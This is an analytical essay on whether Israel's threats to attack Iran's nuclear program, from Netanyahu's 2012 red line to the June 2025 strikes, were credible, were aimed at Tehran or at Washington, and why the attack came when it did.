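The 20 percent stockpile weakens the critics' case. It is the only item for which Netanyahu had set a roughly measurable limit in advance, and Allison expected Iran to reach it within about six months. Production kept rising, to 280 kg by February 2013 according to the IAEA (2013), but Iran processed more than half of what it made into other forms. The Arms Control Association's *The November IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program* (2013) judged the remaining 196 kg to be well below what a weapon would require, so Israel did not break its threat by holding back then.

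By February 2023, Iran was well past the 2012 line. AP's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025) reports that 440.9 kg of 60 percent uranium could be enough for as many as ten bombs, or about 44 kg for each. By that measure, Iran had nearly two bombs' worth in February 2023. Israel waited another 28 months before it openly attacked the enrichment plants. Meanwhile, in December 2024, Iran began feeding 20 percent uranium into the machines at Fordow that made 60 percent. The May 2025 edition of the IAEA report says this raised the plant's output to more than 34 kg a month, about three quarters of a bomb's worth.

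The particles near 84 percent are weaker evidence, because Israel had never said it would go to war over a few particles. On 21 January 2023 inspectors arrived at Fordow unannounced and found two cascades connected in a way that differed substantially from what Iran had declared. Iran told them it had made the change five days earlier, just after their previous visit. Samples they took the next day contained particles enriched to 83.7 percent. FDD's *Iran Enriched Uranium to Near Atomic-Weapons Grade, IAEA Confirms* (2023), from a hawkish Washington think tank, says that the IAEA saw no stockpile enriched to that level and that Iran blamed "unintended" fluctuations.

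### Lines that did not bind Israel

A red line commits a government only if crossing it changes what that government does. Israel's conduct did not obviously change when Iran crossed the 2012 line. In October 2024, when Iran was well past it, Israel bombed missile factories and air defenses and considered hitting the nuclear program too, but held back. Brewer attributes that decision mainly to the Biden administration, which urged Israel to spare the nuclear sites. Israel struck them eight months later, when Trump was the US president and did not urge the same restraint.

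This argument needs qualification, because every threat depends on the consequences of carrying it out. A landlord who threatens to sue over unpaid rent isn't bluffing just because he would drop the case if the lawyers cost more than the debt. In 2012 The Diplomat's *Why Israel Won't Attack Iran* predicted that Israel would not strike, because an attack would alienate Washington, bring down Netanyahu's government and provoke Hezbollah. It likened the threat to that of a gunman who says he will shoot himself. The prediction failed in 2025, but the reasoning has held up fairly well, since Israel attacked after Hezbollah's defeat and with American consent. The delay shows that the red line did not make Israel willing to accept the consequences of attacking in 2012 or 2024, though it may still have affected what consequences Israel would accept.

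Netanyahu is more vulnerable over the need for American approval, a condition he publicly denied. In September 2012 he said that governments which refused to set red lines for Iran "don't have a moral right to place a red light before Israel". Yet American objections helped hold Israel back that year and again in 2024. Ilan Goldenberg, who tracked tensions between Israel and Iran for the Pentagon under Obama, told Michigan Public that for 20 years Washington had told Israel not to strike, while assuring it that the United States could do the job better and would if necessary. Iran's leaders seem to have understood this. The National (2025) reports that they thought Israel wanted to strike but could not without American knowledge and backing. If so, they had a sound reason for discounting the threat.

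Israel may also have lacked the means. Truthout's *How Close Was Israel to Bombing Iran?* reports that Barak and Gabi Ashkenazi, a former chief of the Israeli military, later agreed, on an Israeli program, that the army could not have carried out a successful strike without American involvement. A threat that its maker cannot carry out is closer to a bluff than one that is merely difficult to carry out. A government that felt bound by its line would also have tried to build the force to enforce it, so Barak's complaint about missed military preparation matters. The record on preparation is mixed, because Israel spent years recruiting agents inside Iran, and officials told ProPublica that commando attacks were pivotal to the air campaign of June 2025.

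Defenders of the threats can also count covert sabotage as partial enforcement. Sabotage fits the vow to prevent an Iranian bomb, since any delay helps to keep it, but it is hard to count as enforcement of the red line. Allison (2012), in *Did Bibi's bomb bomb?*, wrote that Iran had advanced despite the best American and Israeli efforts at sanctions and sabotage. Iran had not yet reached Netanyahu's line at that point. If Iran suffers sabotage whether or not it crosses the line, the sabotage gives it no reason to stop there.

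Israel's open strikes of 2024 look more like enforcement, but Iran could have avoided them without giving up any enrichment, because both rounds responded to Iranian missile attacks on Israel. The strikes may also have carried a warning about the nuclear program. Besides air defenses, Israel hit a building in October where Iran had once tested explosives for its weapons program, and, according to Brewer, some Israeli officials alleged that Iran had resumed such work there.

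### A threat that Israel had to carry out

A second argument is that Netanyahu's red line failed by his own standard. He told the United Nations that red lines prevent war. The Washington Times' *For Iran, No Red Line Means Green Light* (2012) took up the phrase and argued that the world should tell Tehran war would follow if it crossed the line. A threat of this kind succeeds when nobody has to carry it out. Iran kept enriching uranium, and in June 2025 there was a war.

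The strikes discredit the claim that threatening Iran would make bombing it unnecessary. The threats' failure is clearer for enrichment than for the bomb, which Iran had not built. Because a sincere threat can still fail, the strikes do not show that Israel never meant its threats.

Iran had made threats of its own. In April 2024 the Revolutionary Guards officer responsible for protecting the nuclear sites warned that Iran would rethink its nuclear doctrine if Israel attacked them. Other officials said that Iran might build a bomb if its existence were at stake. Israel and the United States bombed the sites anyway. Brewer suggests that Israel doubted Iran would follow through, "apparently correctly". Iran's threat failed to deter the attack, and Iran then did not carry it out, although the bombing may have left it unable to. Israel did carry out its own threat, though very late.

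A late strike might still deter other countries. A government considering a similar program could conclude from Iran's experience that coming close to a bomb without having one invites attack, which is roughly Brewer's conclusion. But it could also notice that Iran had years to accumulate uranium after crossing the 2012 line, and hope to finish a weapon in less time. Brewer warns against assuming that the same conditions will recur. Israel and the United States had excellent intelligence on Iran and could defeat its conventional forces, and the next country to seek a bomb may be an American ally, which Washington would find harder to threaten. The strikes may therefore frighten a weak, isolated state that foreign spies know well, but have much less effect on others.

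### Deadlines that passed

The boy-who-cried-wolf argument is about what Tehran learned from the many false alarms. Standpoint's *Israel's Not So Empty Threats* (2012) recalls that in September 2010 the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg, after talking to senior Israeli officials, put the chance of an attack before the following summer at 50 percent. Barak's nine months ran out in August 2012. That summer Efraim Halevy, a former head of the Mossad, said that Iran should "be very fearful of the next 12 weeks". *The Red Line* then moved the date again. Allison and Feldman (2012), in *Why Netanyahu Backed Down*, observed that Netanyahu had ended speculation about an attack before the American election in November by placing the crossing in the next spring or summer. Herzog, a retired Israeli general, expected Israel to return to the decision in the spring, with Netanyahu now publicly committed, but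 Israel did not attack that spring.

Few of these dates were promises. Goldberg was a reporter estimating the odds, Halevy had left office, and Barak's deadline was a forecast. But officials in Tehran had no particular reason to make these distinctions.

One telephone call suggests that Iran had stopped taking Israel's threats seriously. The Week's *Netanyahu is just playing* (2025), citing Ynet, reports that a Western diplomat rang a senior Revolutionary Guards official on the night of Thursday 12 June to ask about an impending Israeli attack. The official, angry at being woken, dismissed it as "talk in the air". They were about to hang up when an explosion sounded down the line. Israel had hit the home of a senior commander in the same neighborhood.

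But the official did not mention past false alarms. He said Israel was playing a game to increase Trump's leverage in Sunday's talks. Fassihi's sources gave much the same reason for the leadership's disbelief. Just Security suggests that Iran also overestimated its own ability to deter an attack. These reasons would explain why Iran did not expect the attack that week even if no Israeli had ever named a date before. The Week mentions two recent false dates, 1 April and 1 May 2025, but it says they left many in Israel's own military unsure whether an attack would come. It does not say that Tehran knew of them.

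Iran's behavior also suggests that it took the general danger of an Israeli attack seriously. In April 2024, after firing missiles at Israel, it closed its nuclear sites to inspectors for a day, apparently because it feared an Israeli strike or sabotage. That October, when the danger was greater, its officials made far fewer threats to build a bomb, which Brewer reads as a sign that they feared provoking an attack. In the week before the war, Iran's Supreme National Security Council publicly promised an immediate response to any strike on the nuclear facilities. More than a decade of missed dates had evidently not convinced Iran's leaders that Israel would never attack. Those missed dates may have made one more rumored date easier to dismiss, but none of these accounts quotes an Iranian official saying so.

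Lost credibility could also have led to war by pressuring Israel to prove it meant its threats. During Netanyahu's public dispute with his former spy chiefs, Brookings' *Israel's Spy Revolt* argued that the less Iran believed the threat, the more likely it was to call Israel's bluff, and the more likely Israel was to attack to back up its words. JTA reported that some current and former Israeli commanders worried at the time that a "calculated bluff" was turning into a commitment. If they were right, each missed deadline gave Israel another reason to strike eventually. There is little sign that this pressure drove the June 2025 strikes. Brewer's reasons for Israel's decision include Iran's nuclear progress, its missile production, favorable military conditions and American consent, but not a need to rescue Israel's reputation.

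## The case that the threats were aimed at Washington

Both of these readings treat Iran as the audience for Israel's threats, but on a third, Israel was mainly trying to alarm the United States. *Restraining an Ally* (Sobelman 2018) makes this case most fully, for 2011 and 2012. Sobelman, a political scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, interviewed former officials of both governments, including Barak and Leon Panetta, the US defense secretary at the time. He concludes that Israel created a war scare to push President Obama toward harsher sanctions on Iran and a firmer American military threat. Iran was still the ultimate target, but Israel was trying to pressure it through an ally with far more power to hurt it.

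### How a threat against Iran put pressure on an ally

Israel had less time to strike than the United States. Barak's "zone of immunity" applied only to Israeli strikes, because American bombers carried munitions that would be able to reach buried sites for years to come. Panetta told Barak that Israel could give Iran "a black eye" while the United States could "deliver the knockout punch". Israel thought it would be too late once Iran's program could survive an Israeli strike and Iran could then build a bomb quickly if it chose, while Obama thought it would be too late once Iran actually started to build one.

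Waiting was therefore riskier for Israel than for the United States. Once Israel lost its own military option, it would have to rely on an American promise, and Barak told Obama that no leader could commit himself to what he would do in a year or two. Scholars of alliances call this worry the fear of abandonment.

The Americans feared the opposite, entrapment, in which an ally drags a country into a war it does not want. Iran might retaliate against American forces after an Israeli attack. Obama already had troops in Iraq and Afghanistan and faced an election in November 2012. This fear did not depend on whether Israel could destroy the nuclear program. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said many in the US government would have thought the purpose of an Israeli raid was "to put us at war with Iran". Israel's limited reach gave Tehran a reason to doubt the threat but could make the same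 threat more alarming in Washington.

Israel wanted Obama to impose sanctions that would cripple Iran's oil trade and central bank, and to threaten force publicly and clearly enough for Iran to believe him. This was compellence aimed at an ally. If the United States did not act, Israel might start a war that the United States would have to finish. According to The Conversation's *How Israel’s military stopped Netanyahu attacking Iran*, Barak reportedly told Panetta that Israel would give the Americans full credit for attacking but would act itself if they did not.

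Israel had previously taken a different position. When Mofaz said in June 2008 that Israel would attack Iran, Barak publicly called the remark harmful, because government policy was not to lead on the issue. In April 2009 the foreign minister, Avigdor Lieberman, said that Israel would not attack even if sanctions failed. Daniel Shapiro told Sobelman that Israel and the United States were following a "coordinated approach" when he became US ambassador to Israel in mid-2011, but within three months they were no longer doing so.

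### The war scare of 2011 and 2012

In 2011 Netanyahu ordered the Mossad and the military to be ready to attack Iran within 15 days. Israeli leaders expected the Americans to notice such preparations. Barak told Sobelman that Washington was following the air force's rehearsals and had inferred that "we were getting ready". Israeli aircraft also flew in and out of Iranian airspace, which some American officials took for a dry run of a commando raid on Fordow. Sobelman dates the flights to late 2011. The Times of Israel's *Israel breached Iran airspace in 2012* and Ynet's *Israeli aircraft flew over Iran on attack test flight*, which summarize the same Wall Street Journal report, put them in 2012.

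Netanyahu and Barak let the Americans see the preparations but kept their intentions secret. They made cabinet ministers sign an extra secrecy agreement that barred even off-the-record briefings on Iran. Amidror, then the national security adviser, said nothing leaked because "the ministers knew nothing". American intelligence could therefore learn that pilots were on alert but not whether anyone had decided to send them.

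Israel also refused to promise a warning. Panetta flew to Israel on 3 October 2011 and asked for notice of any attack, without success. In January 2012 Barak told him that Israel was postponing a joint exercise that would have brought hundreds of American troops to Israel that spring. Panetta asked whether Israel was going to strike. Barak replied that it had not decided but wanted to keep its options open, according to The New York Times' *The Secret History of the Push to Strike Iran* (2019). When Panetta asked for two weeks' notice, Barak recalls refusing even 24 hours, though he promised enough warning to keep American soldiers safe.

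Officials presented the postponement to the Israeli public as a joint decision made partly to save money, and two days later Barak said on army radio that a decision to attack was "very far off". This is some of Sobelman's best evidence about the threats' intended audience. Barak may have wanted to calm Israelis, but if he had mainly been trying to frighten Iran, he would have had little reason to reassure it on the radio while alarming Panetta in private.

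Sobelman's evidence on the press is weaker. In January 2012 the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman predicted in the New York Times Magazine that Israel would strike that year. An extract in Longreads' *Inside Israel’s attempts to slow Iran’s nuclear capabilities* quotes Matthew Kroenig, a former Pentagon adviser, who understood that Israel had refused to rule out an attack or to promise notice of one. James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, soon faced questions about Bergman's article in the Senate. He later told Sobelman that he had wondered how it "got planted". Clapper only suspected this, and the many Israeli leaders Bergman had interviewed may have believed what they told him.

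The Americans responded first by watching Israel more closely. They monitored its military bases, listened to its secret communications and worked out which moonless nights would best hide an attack. After learning of the flights over Iran, Washington sent a second aircraft carrier to the region and, according to Ynet, put fighter jets on alert. In a speech on 2 December 2011, Panetta warned that Iran might retaliate against American ships and bases. Within days, *Israeli-American Strategic Coordination regarding an Israeli Operation against Iran* (Shalom, 2011) placed the speech in the context of growing American concern.

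The White House also sent a senior official to Israel every few weeks, a practice one former official called "Bibisitting", after Netanyahu's nickname. Shapiro told The New York Times that each visit delayed a strike by a couple of weeks, because the Israelis could not attack around the time of a visit without feeling that they had deceived a guest. The administration decided that if Israel attacked, the United States would neither help nor try to stop it. American officials also publicized the opposition of Israel's own security chiefs. In mid-2012 Obama gave Israel's president, Shimon Peres, the Presidential Medal of Freedom, and Peres soon argued publicly against a strike without the United States.

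The Obama administration took other measures to show Israel that it could safely wait. Panetta showed Barak a classified video of a 30,000-pound bunker-buster bomb destroying a full-size replica of Fordow in the American desert. In March 2012 Obama said of his promise to stop an Iranian bomb that "as president of the United States, I don't bluff". Panetta later called this a carefully crafted gesture to the Israelis. The bunker-buster impressed Barak, but he privately wondered whether Obama was bluffing.

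### What Israel got from Washington

Sanctions were Israel's clearest gain. US Treasury officials had held back measures against Iran's central bank and oil sales, which some of them called the "nuclear option", partly because they feared driving up oil prices. The Senate voted unanimously for these measures in December 2011, and Obama then imposed them. The European Union followed with an oil embargo, and in March 2012 Iranian banks lost access to SWIFT, the messaging network used for most international payments. Iran's crude oil exports eventually fell 60 percent from their pre-2011 level.

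Former American officials give the Israeli threat part of the credit for the sanctions on Iran. William Burns, then deputy secretary of state, told Sobelman that Obama would have imposed them anyway, but that without Israel's campaign it might have taken "another year or so". Shapiro said Israel probably pushed the administration to go "farther, faster". The Americans also used the threat to win over other governments, among which Burns named Russia, China, India and the Europeans. Shapiro recalled that Chinese officials listened intently when Americans raised the possibility of an Israeli strike.

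This testimony is fairly persuasive because these officials had spent years at odds with Netanyahu and had no obvious reason to flatter him. But the toughest sanctions began in Congress, where Israel and its supporters were lobbying directly, and Sobelman accepts that it is hard to say definitively how much credit Israel deserves. Lobbying alone might have produced much the same result, perhaps more slowly.

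Israel got less than it wanted on the second demand. Obama's language hardened, but he never committed to attacking at a particular point. In September 2012 Netanyahu openly urged him to draw a red line, and the administration refused. Panetta complained that red lines "are used to try to put people in a corner", which is what Netanyahu was trying to do to Obama. Netanyahu then drew the line himself in a speech at the United Nations. Sobelman treats that speech, which moved the date of the danger into 2013, as the end of the war scare. If he is right, Israel made its most famous threat of the period just as it was giving up its leverage over Washington.

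By then Netanyahu and Barak had fallen out. That month Barak met Rahm Emanuel, the mayor of Chicago and Obama's former chief of staff. Sobelman cites several accounts in which Barak told Emanuel that he no longer favored a strike. The New York Times found no evidence that Barak had turned on Netanyahu. Barak says he changed his mind because there was too little time between a joint exercise and the American election. Israel called off the strike in October.

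The campaign also hastened American talks with Iran, which Netanyahu did not want. An Israeli intelligence official told The New York Times that Netanyahu had "promoted the deal that he fought against afterward". Burns, who helped start the secret negotiations that led to the 2015 agreement, said Israel's preparations gave them "a sense of urgency". Dennis Ross, who handled Iran policy in Obama's first term, agreed that Israeli pressure affected the decision to begin talks. Ned Price, a former spokesman for Obama's National Security Council, disputed this, pointing out that Obama had promised such diplomacy in 2007. Obama may well have wanted an agreement all along and moved faster because he feared a war.

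Even if officials in Tehran had dismissed every Israeli warning as theater, Iran would still have lost the oil revenue to sanctions. On this reading, Israel's failure to attack in 2012 need not mean the threat was empty, because it was conditional on American inaction and the Americans had done part of what Israel asked. The threats should therefore be judged by how they changed American policy. By that test, they succeeded on sanctions, failed to obtain a binding promise of force, and probably helped bring about an agreement that Netanyahu's government rejected.

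A threat aimed at Washington can also lose credibility over time. By 2014 the administration no longer believed Netanyahu's threat, and an American official told Goldberg that it was "too late" for Netanyahu to attack. The view that the threats were aimed at Washington also fits some statements better than others. Sobelman's detailed evidence covers about a year, and applying his argument to every vow an Israeli prime minister made before 2025 would be a stretch.

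### Whether Netanyahu meant to strike

Israel could have aimed its threats at Washington whether or not it meant them. Netanyahu told The New York Times in 2019 that his threat "was not a bluff" and that he would "unequivocally" have attacked if he had had a majority in his cabinet. Bachner's *Israel said again mulling raid on Iran* reports that his office later specified that he meant the smaller security cabinet. In June 2025, during the war, Netanyahu repeated on Israeli television that he had wanted to strike in 2011 and 2012. The Jerusalem Post quotes him as saying that he could not win a majority "in the security establishment or among the cabinet".

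The Los Angeles Times' *Israel abuzz over reports that attacks on Iran were planned, abandoned* (2015) describes a more detailed account that Barak gave in recordings made for a biography. He said that in 2010 Ashkenazi told the leadership that the military was not ready. In 2011 the new chief of staff, Benny Gantz, said it was ready, but two hawkish ministers, Moshe Yaalon and Yuval Steinitz, objected to the likely losses. In 2012 the plans conflicted with the joint exercise. Barak arranged a later date for the exercise, but that turned out to be inconvenient too. Yaalon refused to comment on what he called "distorted versions" of events.

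Other accounts confirm the opposition. At a meeting at Mossad headquarters in November 2010, Meir Dagan, then the agency's head, called an attack foolish, and Diskin told Netanyahu and Barak that they had no authority to start a war without the government's approval. Jewish Journal reports from the same recordings that the heads of the Mossad, the internal security agency and military intelligence opposed a strike in 2011. Three officials told The New York Times that Gantz also opposed one, which is consistent with his having said the military could carry it out. According to The Conversation, the senior commanders unanimously opposed a strike in 2012 and used their contacts in Washington to seek help in restraining Netanyahu.

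This opposition explains how Netanyahu could have wanted to strike but not done so. But it also meant that he could press for a strike knowing that his colleagues would probably stop him. Nobody can know what he would have done with a majority. He made the claim once two weeks before an election and again during a war that he was presenting as the fulfillment of a long-held plan, and he stood to gain from it both times.

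Tamir Pardo, who took over the Mossad in 2011, is an important witness because his agency was preparing for the attack. In Associated Press' *Ex-Israeli spy chief*, based on excerpts released before a 2018 television interview aired, he said that Netanyahu did not give the 15-day order "for the sake of a drill". Pardo took it seriously enough to ask legal advisers who had the authority to start a war. But in the full broadcast, which Sobelman cites, he said a leader might give such an order either because he means it or because he wants somebody in the United States to find out and do something. Pardo had told Sobelman in 2016 that he had doubts "all along". If it was a deception, he said, only one or two people knew, and he was among those duped.

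Amidror believed Netanyahu and Barak were serious. Amos Gilead, a senior defense ministry official, said they acted in every respect as if they were, but that "we will never be able to know". American officials also disagreed. Gary Samore, Obama's adviser on weapons of mass destruction, recalled that Vice President Joe Biden thought it was "all a big bluff", while Obama and Panetta felt real pressure.

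Truthout goes furthest in the other direction, arguing that the threat was always a ploy and that the Obama administration knowingly played along until early 2012. It quotes Yossi Alpher, a former aide to Barak, as saying that retired security officials opposed an attack but kept quiet to avoid spoiling Netanyahu's "successful bluster". It also points out that Barak postponed the exercise in January, which left him plenty of time to prepare a strike that spring, but none came.

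Truthout's explanation of 2010 is less convincing. It links that year's military alert to a nuclear fuel deal that Iran reached with Turkey and Brazil in May, and suggests that Netanyahu was bluffing to keep a UN sanctions vote on track. But the Security Council passed those sanctions in June, so this cannot explain why he and Barak were still discussing an attack plan with the security chiefs in November. US surveillance of Israeli bases also weakens the claim of American collusion. The administration did exploit the threat in its diplomacy, but it would have had little need to spy on the bases if it had known the threat was a bluff.

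The evidence fits an undecided government better than either a firm plan or a pure bluff. Goldenberg, the former Pentagon official, told The New York Times that Israel wanted the world to believe it would strike but "hadn't yet made up its mind". Barak told Sobelman that "it was all real, which doesn't necessarily mean that we would have done it." Real preparations gave Netanyahu both a usable option and a convincing threat, so he did not have to choose between them until someone asked for a final vote.

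### The American entry into the war in June 2025

The June 2025 war seems to bear out what American officials feared in 2012. Israel attacked and the United States followed, a result Israeli officials had worked for. Shih, Strobel and Mekhennet report in *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year* that Israel tried to sway Washington while it prepared for war, because its officials had long believed that a strike with American participation would do more damage. Netanyahu asked for the bunker-buster bomb at the White House in April, according to The New York Times' *How Trump Shifted on Iran Under Pressure From Israel* (2025). Ynet's *Dramatic report* adds that officials in both countries expected an Israeli strike to draw the United States in.

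But Israel handled the 2025 attack differently from the threats of 2012, when Netanyahu and Barak hinted in public and kept the Americans guessing. Shih and colleagues found that senior Israeli officials had decided by March 2025 to attack by June at the latest, with or without the United States. On 9 June Netanyahu told Trump directly that the operation was going ahead, while Israel worked to keep Iran unaware of it. After the call, Trump told his advisers, "I think we might have to help him."

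That remark sounds as if Trump was being entrapped, and he had complained earlier in the year that Netanyahu was trying to drag him into a war. Yet Israel could not force him to join. He kept American aircraft out of the attack at first, and moved toward joining only after seeing how well the Israeli strikes had gone. Even then he limited the American attack to a single night, and he soon made Israel hold back as well. Sobelman had concluded in 2018 that a weaker ally finds it extremely difficult to pull a stronger one into a war against the stronger ally's interests. The events of June 2025 weaken that conclusion but do not overturn it, because Trump had come to see the attack as serving his own interests.

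The American entry therefore supports the view that Washington was always an essential audience for Israel's threats, but it does not show that the earlier ones were bluffs. If anything, Israel's readiness to begin alone in 2025 counts against the claim that it only ever wanted the Americans to do the bombing. Israel had learned by then that American agencies would take its preparations for a strike seriously, and in 2025 those preparations did lead to one.

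The bunker-buster bomb is the clearest link between the two periods. The Pentagon was already developing it, but in January 2012 it stepped up efforts to improve the weapon, and Sobelman counts this among the steps Washington took to reassure Israel. Panetta had shown Barak the bomb destroying a replica of Fordow, and in 2025 American bombers dropped it on the real site. Obama's administration also refined the plans for a strike on Iran, which Trump inherited. Israel's threats in 2012 did not get Obama to attack, but they probably helped give Trump a better means of doing so.

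Netanyahu took a more direct approach before the 2026 Iran war. In December 2025 he asked Trump to approve an Israeli attack on Iran's missile sites, and two months later the United States was a full partner, according to Mazzetti, Barnes and colleagues in *All the President’s men*. When he made the case for a joint war at the White House in February, Trump replied, "Sounds good to me," as The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026) recounts. Netanyahu was again trying to influence Washington, but this time the president was receptive. The pressure of 2012 had worked on Obama because he feared being drawn into a war.

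## Whether Iran's program or the cost of attacking it changed before June 2025

Netanyahu says he wanted to bomb Iran in 2012, and he did so in 2025. The first two readings differ on what changed in between. The attack looks like late enforcement of a real threat if Iran's program had advanced so far that Israel could no longer wait. But if Iran had crossed Israel's red lines years earlier and attacking had just become easier or less risky, those lines explain little about the timing.

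### The order of November 2024

Netanyahu addressed the question "Why now?" on the first day of the war. According to Ynet News, he said he had ordered the elimination of Iran's nuclear program in November 2024 and had first scheduled the attack for late April 2025. 1lurer (2025), an Armenian news site, quotes him as saying that he gave the directive soon after Israel killed Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah in September 2024. He said it was clear to him that Iran, with its alliance breaking up, "would quickly advance its nuclear program", and that Iran then did so.

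By this account, he ordered the attack because of something he expected Iran to do. Four days later, in an interview with Israel's Channel 14, he said Iran had acted first. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the interview, he ordered the attack when Iran formed a secret group to solve the problem of weaponization. JNS's *Striking ayatollahs with great force* quotes him on Iran's weapons work: "What they had done slowly, they suddenly started doing quickly." The sequence matters because he could not have ordered the attack in response to a speed-up that came later, although the speed-up may have kept him from canceling it.

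He did have some intelligence about weapons research in November. Shih and colleagues report that in the summer of 2024 both countries learned that Iranian scientists were gathering to resume theoretical work on weaponization, and that Israeli officials discussed this with the Biden administration in the autumn. But Fordow's output of uranium enriched to 60 percent began to rise sharply in December, after the order.

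The planning started at about the same time as the order. A Wall Street Journal reconstruction, To Vima's *Inside 'Operation Narnia,' the Daring Attack Israel Feared It Couldn't Pull Off*, describes a meeting in November 2024 at which 120 intelligence and air force officials drew up a list of more than 250 targets. The New York Times investigation republished by NZ Herald dates the start of Israel's preparations to December. A person with knowledge of the decision told Shih and colleagues that officials set June as the latest date because Iran would have rebuilt its air defenses by the second half of the year. That reason for hurrying concerns how hard an attack would be, not how close Iran was to a bomb.

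Netanyahu and his defense minister, Israel Katz, approved the attack on 9 June in coordination with the military's chief of staff, according to Lappin's *Iranian scientists were secretly developing nuclear weapon components*. Before then, the main objections had come from Trump. Israel's security chiefs had helped block a strike in 2012, but most of the security establishment now supported one. Danny Citrinowicz, a former head of the Iran desk in military intelligence's research department, was in the minority. After the attack, he told Shih and colleagues that Israel should have given diplomacy a chance and that it no longer knew where Iran's enriched uranium was.

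### What had changed in Iran's program

Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 percent had grown fivefold since February 2023, to 440.9 kg. The Israeli military made this growth central to its public case. In a statement quoted in AFP's *Israel army says had intel Iran nuclear programme* (2025), it said Iran was nearing a "point of no return" because it was trying to produce thousands of kilograms of enriched uranium and had spread its enrichment plants among fortified underground sites. "Thousands" can only be right if it includes uranium enriched to much lower levels. Firstpost's *Nearing the point of no return* also quotes the military's claim that the program had "accelerated significantly in recent months", which is true of Fordow.

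Iran's uranium stockpile was a good reason for alarm but a weak reason to attack in June 2025 in particular. Iran was already well past the line Israel drew in 2012 by early 2023, and Israel had named no larger quantity that would bring an attack. Having enough uranium for a tenth bomb also adds less danger than having enough for the first.

The claims about weaponization would explain the timing better. At a briefing on the morning of 13 June, an Israeli military spokesman said Iran had set up a secret program in which senior scientists ran experiments on every component of a weapon (IDF, 2025). He called this "unequivocal proof" that Iran was working to obtain one in the near future. *Israel says Iran approached 'point of no return'*, a Reuters dispatch (Maher and Cornwell, 2025), notes that the military did not disclose its recent evidence. The military did declassify an intelligence report,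 but that report cited the IAEA's report of 31 May, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Edition* (2025).

A person briefed by Israeli officials told Shih and colleagues that the Israelis believed the scientists were revisiting studies of plastic explosives, neutron radiation and multi-point detonation, a way of triggering a nuclear explosion. Jacob Nagel, a longtime adviser to Netanyahu, said that much of this work took place in universities and was hard to justify as purely civilian. But he also said there had never been a "smoking gun" showing that the scientists had broken new ground on the forbidden parts of a weapon. This is a considerable concession from someone who supported the attack, and it is hard to reconcile with "unequivocal proof".

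Missile production was the other trigger Netanyahu named, though his figure of 3,600 a year was a goal rather than Iran's actual output in June. The missile buildup supports both explanations. According to The New York Times, the Israelis kept planning partly because Iran could use the new missiles to retaliate. If the Israeli government expected to attack eventually, it had good reason to do so before Iran had thousands more of them.

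On 12 June the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its non-proliferation obligations, for the first time in 20 years. The finding strengthened Israel's diplomatic case, but Netanyahu and Katz had approved the attack three days earlier, when at most they may have known the finding was coming.

### What American intelligence was saying

Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, testified in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not reauthorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003. She also called attention to Iran's unprecedented stock of highly enriched uranium, notes Sherman (2025), a fact-checker at PolitiFact. US agencies did not change their view of Khamenei's intentions before the attack. *Israel says Iran was racing toward a nuclear weapon*, by Lillis and Cohen of CNN, reports that the agencies thought Iran was up to three years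 away from being able to build a weapon and deliver it to a target. Netanyahu was saying it would take a few months to a year.

Much of this gap exists because the estimates refer to different things. Netanyahu's officials told Trump in February that Iran was days away from the enrichment it needed, but enrichment provides only the material for a bomb. Building a crude device would take about six months, according to a CIA assessment described in *Killing the 'brain trust'* (Mekhennet, Strobel and colleagues, 2026). Iran could not test such a device beforehand or put it on a ballistic missile. The three-year figure was for a weapon that Iran could deliver. Netanyahu's own estimate is therefore not far-fetched if he meant a crude bomb, but a crude bomb would not have fitted on the missiles he was also warning about.

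American and Israeli spy agencies disagreed less than their countries' leaders did. Since 2023 the CIA had been gathering intelligence that researchers in a unit of Iran's defense ministry were looking for faster ways to build a bomb if Khamenei changed his mind and ordered one. Neither the CIA nor the Mossad believed Iran had started building one. A senior Israeli official told Shih and colleagues that the main difference was "tactical and not substantial", and Israeli officials privately accepted that Khamenei had not ordered a weapon. A person they had briefed did not think Israeli intelligence had distorted its findings, but accused Netanyahu of "taking the inch and running a mile with it".

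Some American officials were more alarmed than Gabbard. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, thought Iran could get a usable weapon sooner if it rushed. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, compared Iran to a football team that had gone 99 yards down the field and would surely try for the touchdown. When reporters asked Trump about Gabbard's testimony, he said, "I don't care what she said" (Michigan Public, 2025). But senior officials in his administration told The New York Times that they knew of no new intelligence showing that Iran was rushing to build a bomb.

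Israel's best argument is that by the spring of 2025, its analysts were no longer sure they would notice in time if Iran started to assemble a weapon. An Israeli official asked Shih and colleagues what would happen if Iran broke out and Israel had no way of noticing, adding, "There is no safety zone left." Netanyahu had made a similar point about the hidden workshop in 2012. This is a serious reason to attack even a country that has not decided to build a bomb. But Israel lost its margin of warning gradually, as the stockpile grew and the research went on, so the argument explains why Israel might attack in 2025 better than it explains why Israel had not attacked in 2023. After interviewing officials and advisers on both sides, Shih and colleagues concluded that Israel was seizing an opportunity more than responding to new intelligence.

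### How an attack became cheaper

For years Israel expected that if it bombed Iran, Iran's allies on Israel's borders would fire on it. Hazan, the political scientist at Hebrew University, told Michigan Public that by June 2025 Hamas was nearly destroyed, Hezbollah had been hit so hard that it was "sitting this one out", and the Syrian regime had collapsed. He said Israel could now carry out such an operation "with little damage to us". An Israeli air force general who helped plan the attack told Mekhennet and colleagues that the plans had changed over the years but "became very concrete" after Hezbollah's defeat and Assad's fall, and he did not mention a discovery about the nuclear program.

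The risk to Israeli pilots had fallen too. After its 2024 strikes on Iran's air defenses, Israel spent months removing those in Lebanon, Syria and Iraq. Raids on the Houthis in Yemen gave the air force practice in long-range strikes. Matan Kahana, a lawmaker and former squadron commander, said new software and munitions let pilots carry out dozens of strikes at once, which they could not have done a few years earlier. Netanyahu told parliament in November 2024 that the October strikes had also hit a component of Iran's nuclear program but had not blocked its path to a weapon, The Jerusalem Post reported.

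Iran's two missile attacks in 2024 had also shown Israel what Iran could do by itself. Israel and its allies stopped most of the missiles. The United States helped with air defense (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), so part of the fall in expected damage depended on US willingness to help again.

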